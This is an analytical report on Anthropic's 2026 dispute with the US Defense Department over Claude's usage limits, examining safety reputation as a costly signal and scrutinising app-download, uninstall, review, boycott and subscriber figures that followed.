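# Safety Reputation as a Competitive Strategy Among AI Developers: Effects on Users, Customers, Staff and Government Contracts

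## What a public limit on use is and how it could change a developer's business

A use limit is a rule, in an AI developer's published policy or in a contract, that forbids customers from using its model for named purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets such limits, as do OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Most use limits attract no attention, but developers have used a few to help sell their models. When Anthropic announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, it listed "strict usage policies" among the things that made Claude "uniquely suited" to national security work.

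A pitch like that relies on a safety reputation, which is what buyers, staff and officials believe, accurately or not, about how careful a developer is to avoid harm. Whether that reputation brings in money depends a good deal on the buyer. Seven months after that announcement, the Pentagon cut Anthropic off over two of its usage rules. The next day, Claude was the most popular free app on Apple's US chart, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

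### The dispute up to 28 February 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's was a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but legally binding way to pay for prototypes without all the rules of an ordinary contract. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024.

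The best record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts in the lawsuit Anthropic later brought. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The department wanted to replace every usage restriction with an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for everything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy says. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Claude could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department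 to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would bar it from specified government work by designating it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

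The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can already lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. He refused to change his position on either use, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

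President Trump did not wait for the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for heavy users such as the military. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Neither man cited a legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk*, noted the following Monday. (The courts have since disagreed about the designation. A district judge largely sided with Anthropic in August and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, was still expecting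 a decision on a rehearing in late November.)

That same night, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) appeared on the evening of 27 February, Washington time. OpenAI published an account of the terms on 28 February.

### Policies, contract terms and refusals

A published policy is the weakest kind of limit on use, because the developer can change it. Anthropic says it updates its Usage Policy regularly. It also had a looser version for the military well before the dispute that allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

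A contract term is harder to change because the other side has to agree, but how tightly it binds depends on the wording. In the last days of the negotiation, an Anthropic spokesperson complained that the Pentagon's proposed compromise came with legalese that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, later called Google's agreement with the Pentagon "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

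OpenAI's contract is a useful specimen because the company printed part of it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language beneath them opens by granting use "for all lawful purposes". It then bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read literally, that forbids what the rules already forbid. OpenAI's answer is that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so that a later change in the law would not loosen it. (OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on surveillance within days.)

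If a limit is breached, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, an answer that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* met with open disbelief. Termination costs the developer revenue, and the developer has to find out about the breach first. According to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, and Anthropic could not directly see what the department did with Claude. OpenAI emphasized that it, by contrast, would run its models only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters and with its own security-cleared staff involved, so that it could check compliance itself. If that works as described, it is a real advantage over relying on the customer's promise.

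In a public refusal, a developer openly turns down a particular buyer. This doesn't stop the buyer from using another developer's model for the same purpose, so it doesn't directly protect anyone. Unlike publishing a policy, however, refusing a buyer means visibly giving up a sale.

### Why a limit that costs nothing tells buyers little

Outsiders can't observe how much a developer cares about harm. They can read its policy, but an unscrupulous firm can publish the same list of forbidden uses as a scrupulous one at no cost. The standard solution is a costly signal, an act that reveals a firm's intentions because a firm without them would not accept the losses it brings. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains this in terms of resolve. Actors who care less about an issue aren't willing to accept the losses, so accepting them distinguishes the actors who care more.

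Some simple algebra shows when this works. Let *c* be what a limit costs the developer in lost sales. Let *b* be what it gains, in money, from people believing that it is careful. And let *v* be what keeping the limit is worth, beyond money, to a developer that really does care. An indifferent developer keeps the limit only if *b* is greater than *c*. A caring one keeps it if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. So the limit separates the two only when

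*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

If *c* is zero, both developers adopt the limit and buyers learn nothing about their motives. The same happens if caution attracts so much business that *b* exceeds *c* and everyone can see this in advance, because the indifferent developer then refuses the Pentagon too. A safety stance is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's motives when it more reliably attracts business.

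Judged by what Amodei knew when he published his statement, it looks like a business risk. He faced the threat of designation and could not know how many subscribers a refusal might bring. But Hegseth called it "corporate virtue-signaling", and a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Outsiders cannot rule out that motive, though refusing for the sake of publicity would have been reckless.

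Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, sort costly signals into four kinds by when the sender bears the cost. The first is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, like the one Amodei made. The second is a cost borne at the start. For example, Amodei said in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is the company's own figure, without a breakdown, but if it is roughly right, the sum may exceed everything the Pentagon agreement could have paid. The third is a commitment to bear costs in installments, which roughly describes OpenAI's promise of continuing checks. The fourth is an upfront cost that the sender partly earns back later, and CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

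### Who can reward a limit, and how easily they can leave

Consumers use a free version or pay for a subscription, typically around $20 a month. They can leave in a minute or two, losing some saved conversations and a habit, and they can keep two assistants on the same phone. This makes consumers the quickest group to react to news, but those who join because they approve of a developer can leave just as quickly.

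Business customers buy accounts for their employees, or pay by volume to build Claude or ChatGPT into their own software. In January 2026 Amodei reportedly said they made up about 80% of Anthropic's business and considered them a fairly stable source of income. They are stable partly because a company that has built on one model must rework and retest its software before it can rely on another. The effects of a safety stance would therefore tend to appear slowly, in new deals and renewals, unless someone forces customers to decide sooner. The February orders, for example, were aimed at Anthropic's sales to numerous private firms as well as to agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*.

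Governments buy AI models directly and through contractors that build them into larger systems. Becoming a supplier is slow, and Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its Top Secret facility clearance. How quickly agencies stop using a model varies a lot. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, while the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to stop using it. The Congressional Research Service listed how difficult and costly it is to switch models among the questions Congress might want to ask. Unlike any other customer, a government also has the power to tell third parties to stop buying.

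Staff supply labor to a developer rather than buy its products, and experienced AI researchers have plenty of rival employers to choose from. Resigning is legally easy, though it can mean losing unvested shares. Staff also see far more of a developer's conduct than any customer does, so they are harder to impress with a policy page. Turner's public criticism of Google is a small example of this.

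### The race to the top and its opposite

In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Amodei argued that the way Anthropic competes can spark a "race to the top" on safety. His favorite example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's commitment to tighten security and safeguards as its models become more capable. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that within months "the other companies all followed suit", and that "we were able to set an example for the ecosystem."

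The mechanism works only if customers prefer the careful developer and rivals notice the lost sales and copy that developer. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against counting on this but concedes that when models are unreliable or untrustworthy, customers get upset and developers hurry to fix them.

The opposing argument is that the least restrictive seller wins. If several suppliers offer similar quality, a buyer who wants the option of a forbidden use will choose the one with the fewest limits. The developer that kept its limits loses the sale, the use may go ahead anyway, and other developers learn that limits lose business. Hegseth said nearly as much on 24 February, when he told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. His January order had gone further by making the absence of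 limits a condition of sale. DW reported that the Pentagon left Anthropic out when it later signed up a group of AI suppliers. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that "all of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives", and he named Anthropic as the most striking case.

Much of the disagreement depends on whom a limit protects. A bank that buys Claude will pay for accuracy because the bank suffers from the errors. A ban on mass surveillance protects people who are not party to the sale. For the Pentagon, the ban removes an option and gives nothing in return, but it may be a reason for a consumer who dislikes surveillance to subscribe. Both arguments can therefore be right for different buyers. OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation well. It accepted the lawful-purposes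 clause that the Pentagon wanted, then told the public that its agreement had more guardrails than any before it, including Anthropic's.

### How many subscribers would replace the contract

The Pentagon agreement is capped at $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. A subscriber at $20 a month pays $240 a year, so about 417,000 extra subscribers would replace that amount.

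This figure is rough. A ceiling is the most that the government may spend, and the July 2025 announcements don't include the sum actually paid. If the Pentagon had spent half, 208,000 subscribers would be enough. The calculation also ignores costs, including the computing power that every subscriber uses. Suppose that Anthropic kept 40 cents of each subscription dollar and 60 cents of each contract dollar (both numbers are invented). It would then need 625,000 subscribers to come out even.

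The 417,000 new subscribers would all have to stay and pay for the full year. If they all joined at once and 5% of those remaining cancelled each month, also an invented rate, the average new subscriber would pay for about nine months of the first year, and Anthropic would need roughly 544,000 of them. These totals should include only people who would not have subscribed anyway.

The Pentagon agreement could have paid Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) that the company reported on 12 February 2026. If business customers provided 80% of that revenue, or about $11.2 billion, losing 1% of their spending would cost Anthropic $112 million a year, more than the agreement could have paid.

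## What app downloads and uninstalls did, and what the figures measure

The widely quoted numbers from the weekend of 28 February are mostly percentage changes in app downloads, deletions and reviews, and none is a count of subscribers. Most come from a single blog post by the market research firm Sensor Tower, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Lee gives hardly any totals, and nearly every figure in the post is the percentage change in a daily count from the day before. The main ones are below, with a dash where Lee gives no figure.

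| Estimated change from the day before | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 Mar | Mon 2 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, US downloads | +37% | +51% | – | – |
| ChatGPT, US downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | – |
| ChatGPT, US uninstalls | – | +295% | – | – |
| ChatGPT, one-star reviews on Apple's store | – | +775% | +100% | +480% |
| Claude, US daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | – |
| ChatGPT, US daily users | – | −13% | −5% | – |

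Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling from Thursday's level (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07). ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday, but this reversed a 14% rise on Friday and left them at about Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 ≈ 0.99). On Sunday they were about 6% below Thursday's level.

ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday and visits to its website fell 16%, but some of that drop probably happens every Saturday, because many people use chatbots for work or school. A fair test would compare one Saturday with another. Lee compares website visits on Sunday 1 March with "the previous week" and finds them down 17%, but the date given for the previous week is 23 February, a Monday.

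Percentages also don't show the difference in size between the two apps. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose 10% and ChatGPT's rose 3%. Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience is 60 times Claude's. If that ratio holds for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many that day as Claude did.

### When Claude took the lead, and on which phones

The date Claude overtook ChatGPT depends on the measure. Claude became the top free iPhone app in the US on 28 February and passed ChatGPT in combined US downloads on iPhone and Android on 2 March. By 4 March, it was also ahead of ChatGPT on Google Play's US chart for Android apps.

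Claude probably reached first place on the US iPhone chart on 28 February. Lee gives that date, as does *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) by Apptopia, a rival analytics firm, though 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) gives 1 March. Claude soon led in other countries too, including Germany. ChatGPT regained first place in the US later in March, according to 9to5Mac.

Reports of Claude's ranking on Android contradict one another. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put Claude fifth and ChatGPT second on Google Play on the Monday. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* put Claude fourth in the US and ChatGPT first. But an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, cited Sensor Tower in reporting that Claude was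 the most popular app "for all phone systems in the U.S. on Monday". Readers could easily take that to mean that Claude was first on Google Play.

Lee reports that Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time on 2 March. This almost certainly refers to combined iPhone and Android downloads, where a large enough lead on iPhones can outweigh a deficit on Android. For example, if Claude had 70,000 iPhone downloads and 20,000 on Android, and ChatGPT had 45,000 and 40,000 (all four numbers are invented), Claude would lead by 90,000 to 85,000 while trailing on Google Play.

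The Wednesday date comes from Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon*, an article for the German technology site heise. 9to5Google's *Claude hits one million daily signups, passing ChatGPT in Google Play Store* (2026) also placed Claude first in both US app stores, using rankings from the analytics firm Appfigures.

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* put Claude first in "U.S. app downloads" on the Saturday of the first weekend, which was true of the iPhone chart. But Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT still had more US downloads than Claude on both 28 February and 1 March, which fits the date Lee gives for Claude overtaking ChatGPT.

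### How charts and download estimates work

A chart position compares an app's recent performance with that of other apps, though Apple and Apptopia give different periods for "recent". In *App Store* (2025), a report required by EU law, Apple describes its top charts as a selection of the apps with the most downloads over roughly the past 24 hours. Apptopia says in *App store rank explained* that rank also depends on how much people use an app and on an average over four to seven days. It bases this partly on Instagram, which stays in the US top 20 almost every day although most Americans who want it already have it.

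Apple's account deserves more weight because Apple runs the chart, while Apptopia infers the formula from outside, though Apple mentions it only briefly in a long document. If the chart covers 24 hours, Claude's first place on Saturday reflects what people did after Amodei's refusal, whereas a week's average would include several days when few people had heard of the dispute. Google says only that popularity heavily influences the charts in its own store.

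On either account, first place doesn't show how many people downloaded the app, how far ahead it was, or whether it has the most users. It is also usually brief. *Top app store apps developers* (2026) counts 568 apps that have reached the top of the App Store, of which 478 stayed there for ten days or fewer and 130, including Taco Bell's, for a single day.

Download figures are estimates that outside firms produce with statistical models. Appfigures trains its models on real downloads from hundreds of thousands of apps whose owners share their numbers, then applies them to public app store data. Apptopia does much the same with more than 225,000 apps, according to *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?*, and collects each app's rank, ratings and price every hour. If a firm uses rank to estimate downloads, an app that jumps in the chart will also get a higher download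 estimate, so the two measures are not fully independent.

Sensor Tower also relies on a panel of consumers whose devices report their activity, and it describes this sample as representative. *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), a skeptical post on John Gruber's blog Daring Fireball, reported that the panel's members came largely from free apps that Sensor Tower itself published. These included screen-time trackers for people trying to use their phones less and an ad blocker that routed all of a phone's traffic through the company. People who use such apps may not resemble the public. The panel may have changed since 2023, but nobody outside Apple, Google and the developers can check its usage estimates.

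Uninstall estimates probably deserve less trust than download estimates. Neither store publishes a chart of deletions, so uninstall estimates presumably rely mostly on the panel. Sudden surges are also hard to estimate. When Meta launched Threads in 2023, a Sensor Tower managing director joked to CNBC that the launch had broken the firm's models. A rise as large as 295% is unlikely to be pure noise, but the figure may be imprecise, and the post gives no margin of error.

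### What a 295% rise in uninstalls amounts to

Suppose Americans deleted ChatGPT from 10,000 phones on Friday 27 February. This number is illustrative, since Lee doesn't give the real one. A 295% rise would add 29,500 deletions, making Saturday's total 39,500, almost four times Friday's.

Lee also reports a figure that attracted much less attention. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were 200% above the average of the previous 30 days, or three times as high. This is stronger evidence than the 295% because the baseline isn't a single Friday. If the 30-day average was also 10,000, there would have been 30,000 uninstalls a day, or 80,000 extra over the four days. The last three days would have averaged about 27,000, so uninstalls would have fallen after Saturday but stayed well above the earlier average.

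At the end of February, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. The extra 29,500 deletions would be about 0.003% of those weekly users. But this comparison understates the loss, because it divides one day's deletions in one country by a week's users worldwide, many of whom use the website and have no app to delete. The right denominator is the number of American phones with ChatGPT installed, which Lee doesn't report.

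The answer also depends on the invented baseline. If Americans deleted ChatGPT from 100,000 phones on the Friday, Saturday's extra 295,000 deletions would equal 0.03% of weekly users. For the extra deletions to equal 1%, Americans would need to have deleted it from about three million phones on the Friday, before the deal was news.

Several outlets misreported the comparison. Knop reported that people uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often "than usual", though Lee was comparing Saturday with Friday. Lee also wrote that ChatGPT had "averaged a 9% DoD [day-over-day] uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days. Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* reported this as daily uninstall rates of around 9%, which is implausible because an app losing 9% of its users every day would lose half of them within eight days.

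The 9% is evidently an average of daily changes, and such averages overstate growth when the count fluctuates. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, they rise by 50% and then fall by 33%, which averages to a rise of about 8% a day with no overall growth. Steady growth of 9% a day would have multiplied uninstalls thirteenfold in a month.

Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. The account stays open, payments continue until the customer stops them, and ChatGPT still works in a browser. It's also unclear whether OpenAI loses money when free users leave. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one commenter asked whether giving up the free version would hurt the company by worrying its investors or help it by saving computing power, but nobody in the thread had an answer.

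People can also download Claude without giving up ChatGPT. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that about one in five chatbot users has more than one of the apps installed, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. Some of Claude's new users must therefore have added it as a second app.

Alberto also estimated how much revenue OpenAI would lose if 10 million people quit ChatGPT, a deliberately high guess that is well above anything the app data supports. If 5% of them were paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the company's 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion. (Alberto puts it at 0.33%, which seems to be a slip.)

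### One-star reviews

The most dramatic percentage in Lee's post, a 775% rise in one-star reviews on Saturday, was an increase from about 50 reviews to about 430. It is the only percentage in the post that can be converted to rough numbers, because Lee also gives a total. ChatGPT received over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, a 480% increase on Sunday, which implies about 860 on Sunday. Sunday's count was double Saturday's, so Saturday had about 430. Saturday's count was 8.75 times Friday's, so Friday had about 50.

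ChatGPT received more than ten times as many one-star reviews on Monday as on Saturday. Five-star reviews fell by half over the weekend and by another 42% on Monday. Apple replaces a user's old review when they submit a new one, so one account can't leave several bad reviews of the same app. Still, 5,000 people are a tiny, self-selected share of ChatGPT's users. Leaving a bad review takes less effort than cancelling, and reviewers can keep using the app.

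### What QuitGPT counted

The largest numbers came from QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began weeks before the Pentagon deal, in response to a $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political fund by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February, more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on its website saying they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign soon advertised a far higher figure, which Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) described as the number of users who had pledged to cancel.

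The campaign's own definition was much looser. On a mid-February copy of its website, QuitGPT claimed only that people had "taken action", which it defined in a footnote as sharing the boycott on social media or joining on the site. Someone who reposted a graphic but never had a ChatGPT account would qualify. Around 27 February, when the count stood at 1.2 million, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter noticed that visitors could tick several boxes, only one of which was "I cancelled my subscription", and that the total appeared to include everyone who had ticked any of them.

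The boycott campaign's count was above 1.5 million on 2 March, and *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) correctly described it as a mixture of cancellations, social media posts and sign-ups. The count passed 2.5 million within about a week of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) kept the mixed definition, but The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported that 2.5 million users had "already left". The campaign later claimed four million, based on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

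No outside body appears to have checked any of these totals, as TechRadar and Tom's Guide warned readers in February. The campaign hasn't shown how it avoids counting a person twice if they both sign and post, or how it turns app usage data into a number of people. If it takes that data from firms like Sensor Tower, its total isn't independent evidence of the uninstall surge.

The count is also an unreliable measure of anger about the Pentagon, because at least 700,000 of the "actions" came before OpenAI's deal, and the total may have been as high as 1.2 million by then. Not everyone who quit was moving to Claude. QuitGPT also recommended Google's Gemini and three smaller, more private services.

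Even taken at face value, 2.5 million is less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The number of cancelled subscriptions inside it is unknown.

### Sign-ups and paying subscribers

Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring what matters, but they are selective. A spokesperson told EMARKETER that free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that paid subscribers had "more than doubled this year". Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's experiments division, announced that more than a million people were signing up every day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day*.

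The million is a worldwide count of new accounts, which are free to open, so multiplying it by $20 would not give subscription revenue. The doubling refers to paying customers, but Anthropic gave no starting number. To take two invented examples, doubling from 500,000 subscribers would add more than the 417,000 needed to replace the Pentagon agreement, while doubling from 200,000 would add fewer than half that many. The growth is also measured from January, almost two months before Amodei's refusal.

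Two outside estimates are consistent with the company's claims. Lee estimates that Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought inside the app rose 28% on 27 February and 25% the next day, or 60% over the two days. This is the only figure from that weekend that measures revenue, but it combines renewals with new subscriptions and excludes payments made on Claude's website.

The other estimate comes from Indagari, a firm that analyzed card payments by about 28 million US consumers for TechCrunch. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026), Indagari found that Claude gained paid subscribers in record numbers, that former customers returned at a record rate in February, and that growth continued into early March. Payment data is better evidence of paying customers than any download chart. But the surge was especially strong between January and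 February, and Amodei didn't publish his refusal until 26 February.

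## How much the stance caused, and whether new users stayed

Claude had been climbing the app rankings for a month before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. In late January it was outside the top 100 free iPhone apps in the US. Anthropic told EMARKETER that it was No. 42 on 8 February, and 9to5Mac reports that it first entered the top ten on 13 February. Anthropic also said that daily sign-ups had tripled since November, according to Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic's Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026).

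Website visits show more clearly than chart ranks how much of the growth came before the refusal. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economics paper on AI markets, reports that claude.ai had 202.9 million visits in January, 287.9 million in February and 722.2 million in March. Average daily visits rose 57% from January to February, from 6.5 million to 10.3 million, and the refusal could have affected only the last three days of February. In March they rose another 127%, to 23.3 million.

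How much of March's rise the dispute caused depends on what would have happened without it, and several other things were drawing people to Claude at the time.

### Other reasons to try Claude

Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February, with a campaign that presented Claude as an assistant without adverts just as OpenAI was bringing them to ChatGPT. In *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%*, a post for Appfigures, Nelson (2026) connects the campaign with Claude's rise in the charts. The dates fit, since Claude was No. 42 on the day of the game and in the top ten five days later. But Claude's US downloads doubled over 27 and 28 February, almost three weeks after the game, so the advert is a poor explanation for that jump.

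Dislike of adverts could have driven users away from ChatGPT for much longer than the campaign did, because OpenAI kept showing more of them. By the end of May, it was showing about 12 times as many as in the first week of March, according to Sensor Tower estimates in ZDNet Korea's *역대 최단 10억명 챗GPT, 1년 만에 점유율 절반 흔들렸다* (2026).

Anthropic was also releasing products quickly. Cowork, which handles office tasks and files, came out in January, and a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed on 5 February. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) credits product launches and viral marketing, as well as the dispute, for the subscriber surge in Indagari's card data, which was steepest from late January through February. (Computer Use, a feature that lets Claude operate a customer's computer, arrived only in late March and can't explain any of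 this.)

The business site Quartz places the surge in the same card data between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's statement, before OpenAI had a deal with the Defense Department or Anthropic had sued it. Some people may have subscribed because they had read about the negotiations, but the surge can't be evidence for Quartz's argument that consumers had noticed the moral contrast between Anthropic, which was suing the department, and OpenAI, which was working with it.

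Other card data suggests that spending on Claude turned upward even earlier. *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) dates the change to around the end of 2025, using figures from Consumer Edge, which tracks US card purchases. In March 2026 the average paying Claude customer spent $63, against $22 for the average OpenAI customer. Frommer attributes the gap to Claude's $100 and $200 monthly plans and to charges for extra use. People who use Claude for hours a day have reason to choose the $200 plan, but someone taking part in a buycott, which means buying from a firm to reward its conduct, has little. However, EMARKETER reports that most new subscribers chose the $20 plan, so the heaviest spenders and the new subscribers may be largely different people.

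User ratings also weakly suggest that the product itself was a factor. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) survey, Claude's users rated it 4.00 on average for technical tasks, while ChatGPT's users rated ChatGPT 3.65. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.07), and Claude scored substantially worse than ChatGPT on speed and interface.

In the first days of March, Anthropic also promoted a tool for copying what another chatbot has stored about a user into Claude. The tool makes it easier to leave ChatGPT but doesn't give users a reason to, so it probably amplified the effect of the other causes. It came too late to explain the downloads of 27 and 28 February.

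Publicity could also have helped Claude, whatever the dispute was about. Many Americans had probably never heard of Claude before it was on the news. Others were angry with OpenAI and wanted an alternative. Axios reported that a Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes, and that some people cited Brockman's political donation as part of their reason for leaving. Those people might have moved to any competent rival.

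A second clash with Washington provides a rough test of the publicity explanation. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). This put Claude in the news again, but this time Anthropic had not made a refusal that users might admire. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) suggested that the clash had helped consumer adoption. Traffic estimates don't support this. Monthly visits to claude.ai varied by only about 2% between May and August, and app downloads fell slightly from June to July. This is weak evidence that publicity alone doesn't explain what happened in March, because losing the best models would also have put off new users.

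### How an analyst could estimate the effect

No published study appears to have estimated how many users the refusal brought Anthropic. The academic paper *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the app surge as a sign that the "mission-market alignment" Anthropic claims may be real, but does not estimate the effect.

The closest thing to a statistical test is a series of surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, which asked representative samples of US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% on 13–15 March and 4.3% on 3–5 April. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the log-odds of use, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share of adults using Claude, and gave more weight to the more precise surveys. The upward slope was just significant (*p* = 0.0448, one-sided), and no other service had a significant rise. Claude's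 rise would not have been significant if Epoch AI had corrected for ten simultaneous tests.

Only about 50 to 90 people in each survey wave used Claude. No wave predates the dispute, and Claude was already the top iPhone app when the first one began. Epoch AI says it can't attribute the rise to any event. If the estimates are right, an extra 1.4% of adults, or roughly 3.7 million people, were using Claude by mid-March. About one in nine would have to subscribe for a year to reach the 417,000 subscribers needed to replace the Pentagon agreement.

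With better data, an analyst could extend the trend from before 27 February and count everything above it as the effect. The table below applies this method to claude.ai visits, using assumed baselines. The totals for April (824 million) and May (at least 947 million) come from a Similarweb report on Anthropic, summarized in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Each row assumes a different number of daily visits without the dispute and shows how many millions of visits above that level could be due to the dispute.

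| Daily visits without the dispute | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at February's level | +403 | +516 | +628 |
| Rise by another 3.7 million each month | +288 | +291 | +281 |
| Rise by another 57% each month | +221 | +63 | −289 |

Under the three assumptions, between 31% and 56% of March visits were due to the dispute. By May, whether the dispute helped depends on the assumption. The last row would mean that Claude lost 289 million visits because of the refusal to the Pentagon, which is hard to believe, but so is growth of 57% every month. Two months of data aren't enough to determine which trend to extend. February is also a poor baseline because it includes both the Super Bowl and the first three days after Amodei's statement.

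Comparing Claude with another app would help remove the effect of anything that influenced all chatbots, such as growing interest in AI. The standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other app's growth from the change in Claude's. Claude's growth in daily visits rose 70 percentage points, from 57% in February to 127% in March. If Gemini's had risen from 5% to 10% (invented numbers), the estimated effect would be 70 − 5 = 65 points.

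Subtracting Gemini's growth from Claude's isolates the effect of the dispute only if the dispute did not affect Gemini and the two apps would otherwise have changed in the same way. Neither condition holds. QuitGPT was recommending Gemini to people who left ChatGPT, so some of Gemini's growth came from the dispute, and subtracting it would understate the effect on Claude. Google was also promoting Gemini heavily on Android phones, which The Decoder considers a likely cause of its growth. ChatGPT is an even worse comparison because the dispute drove users away from it.

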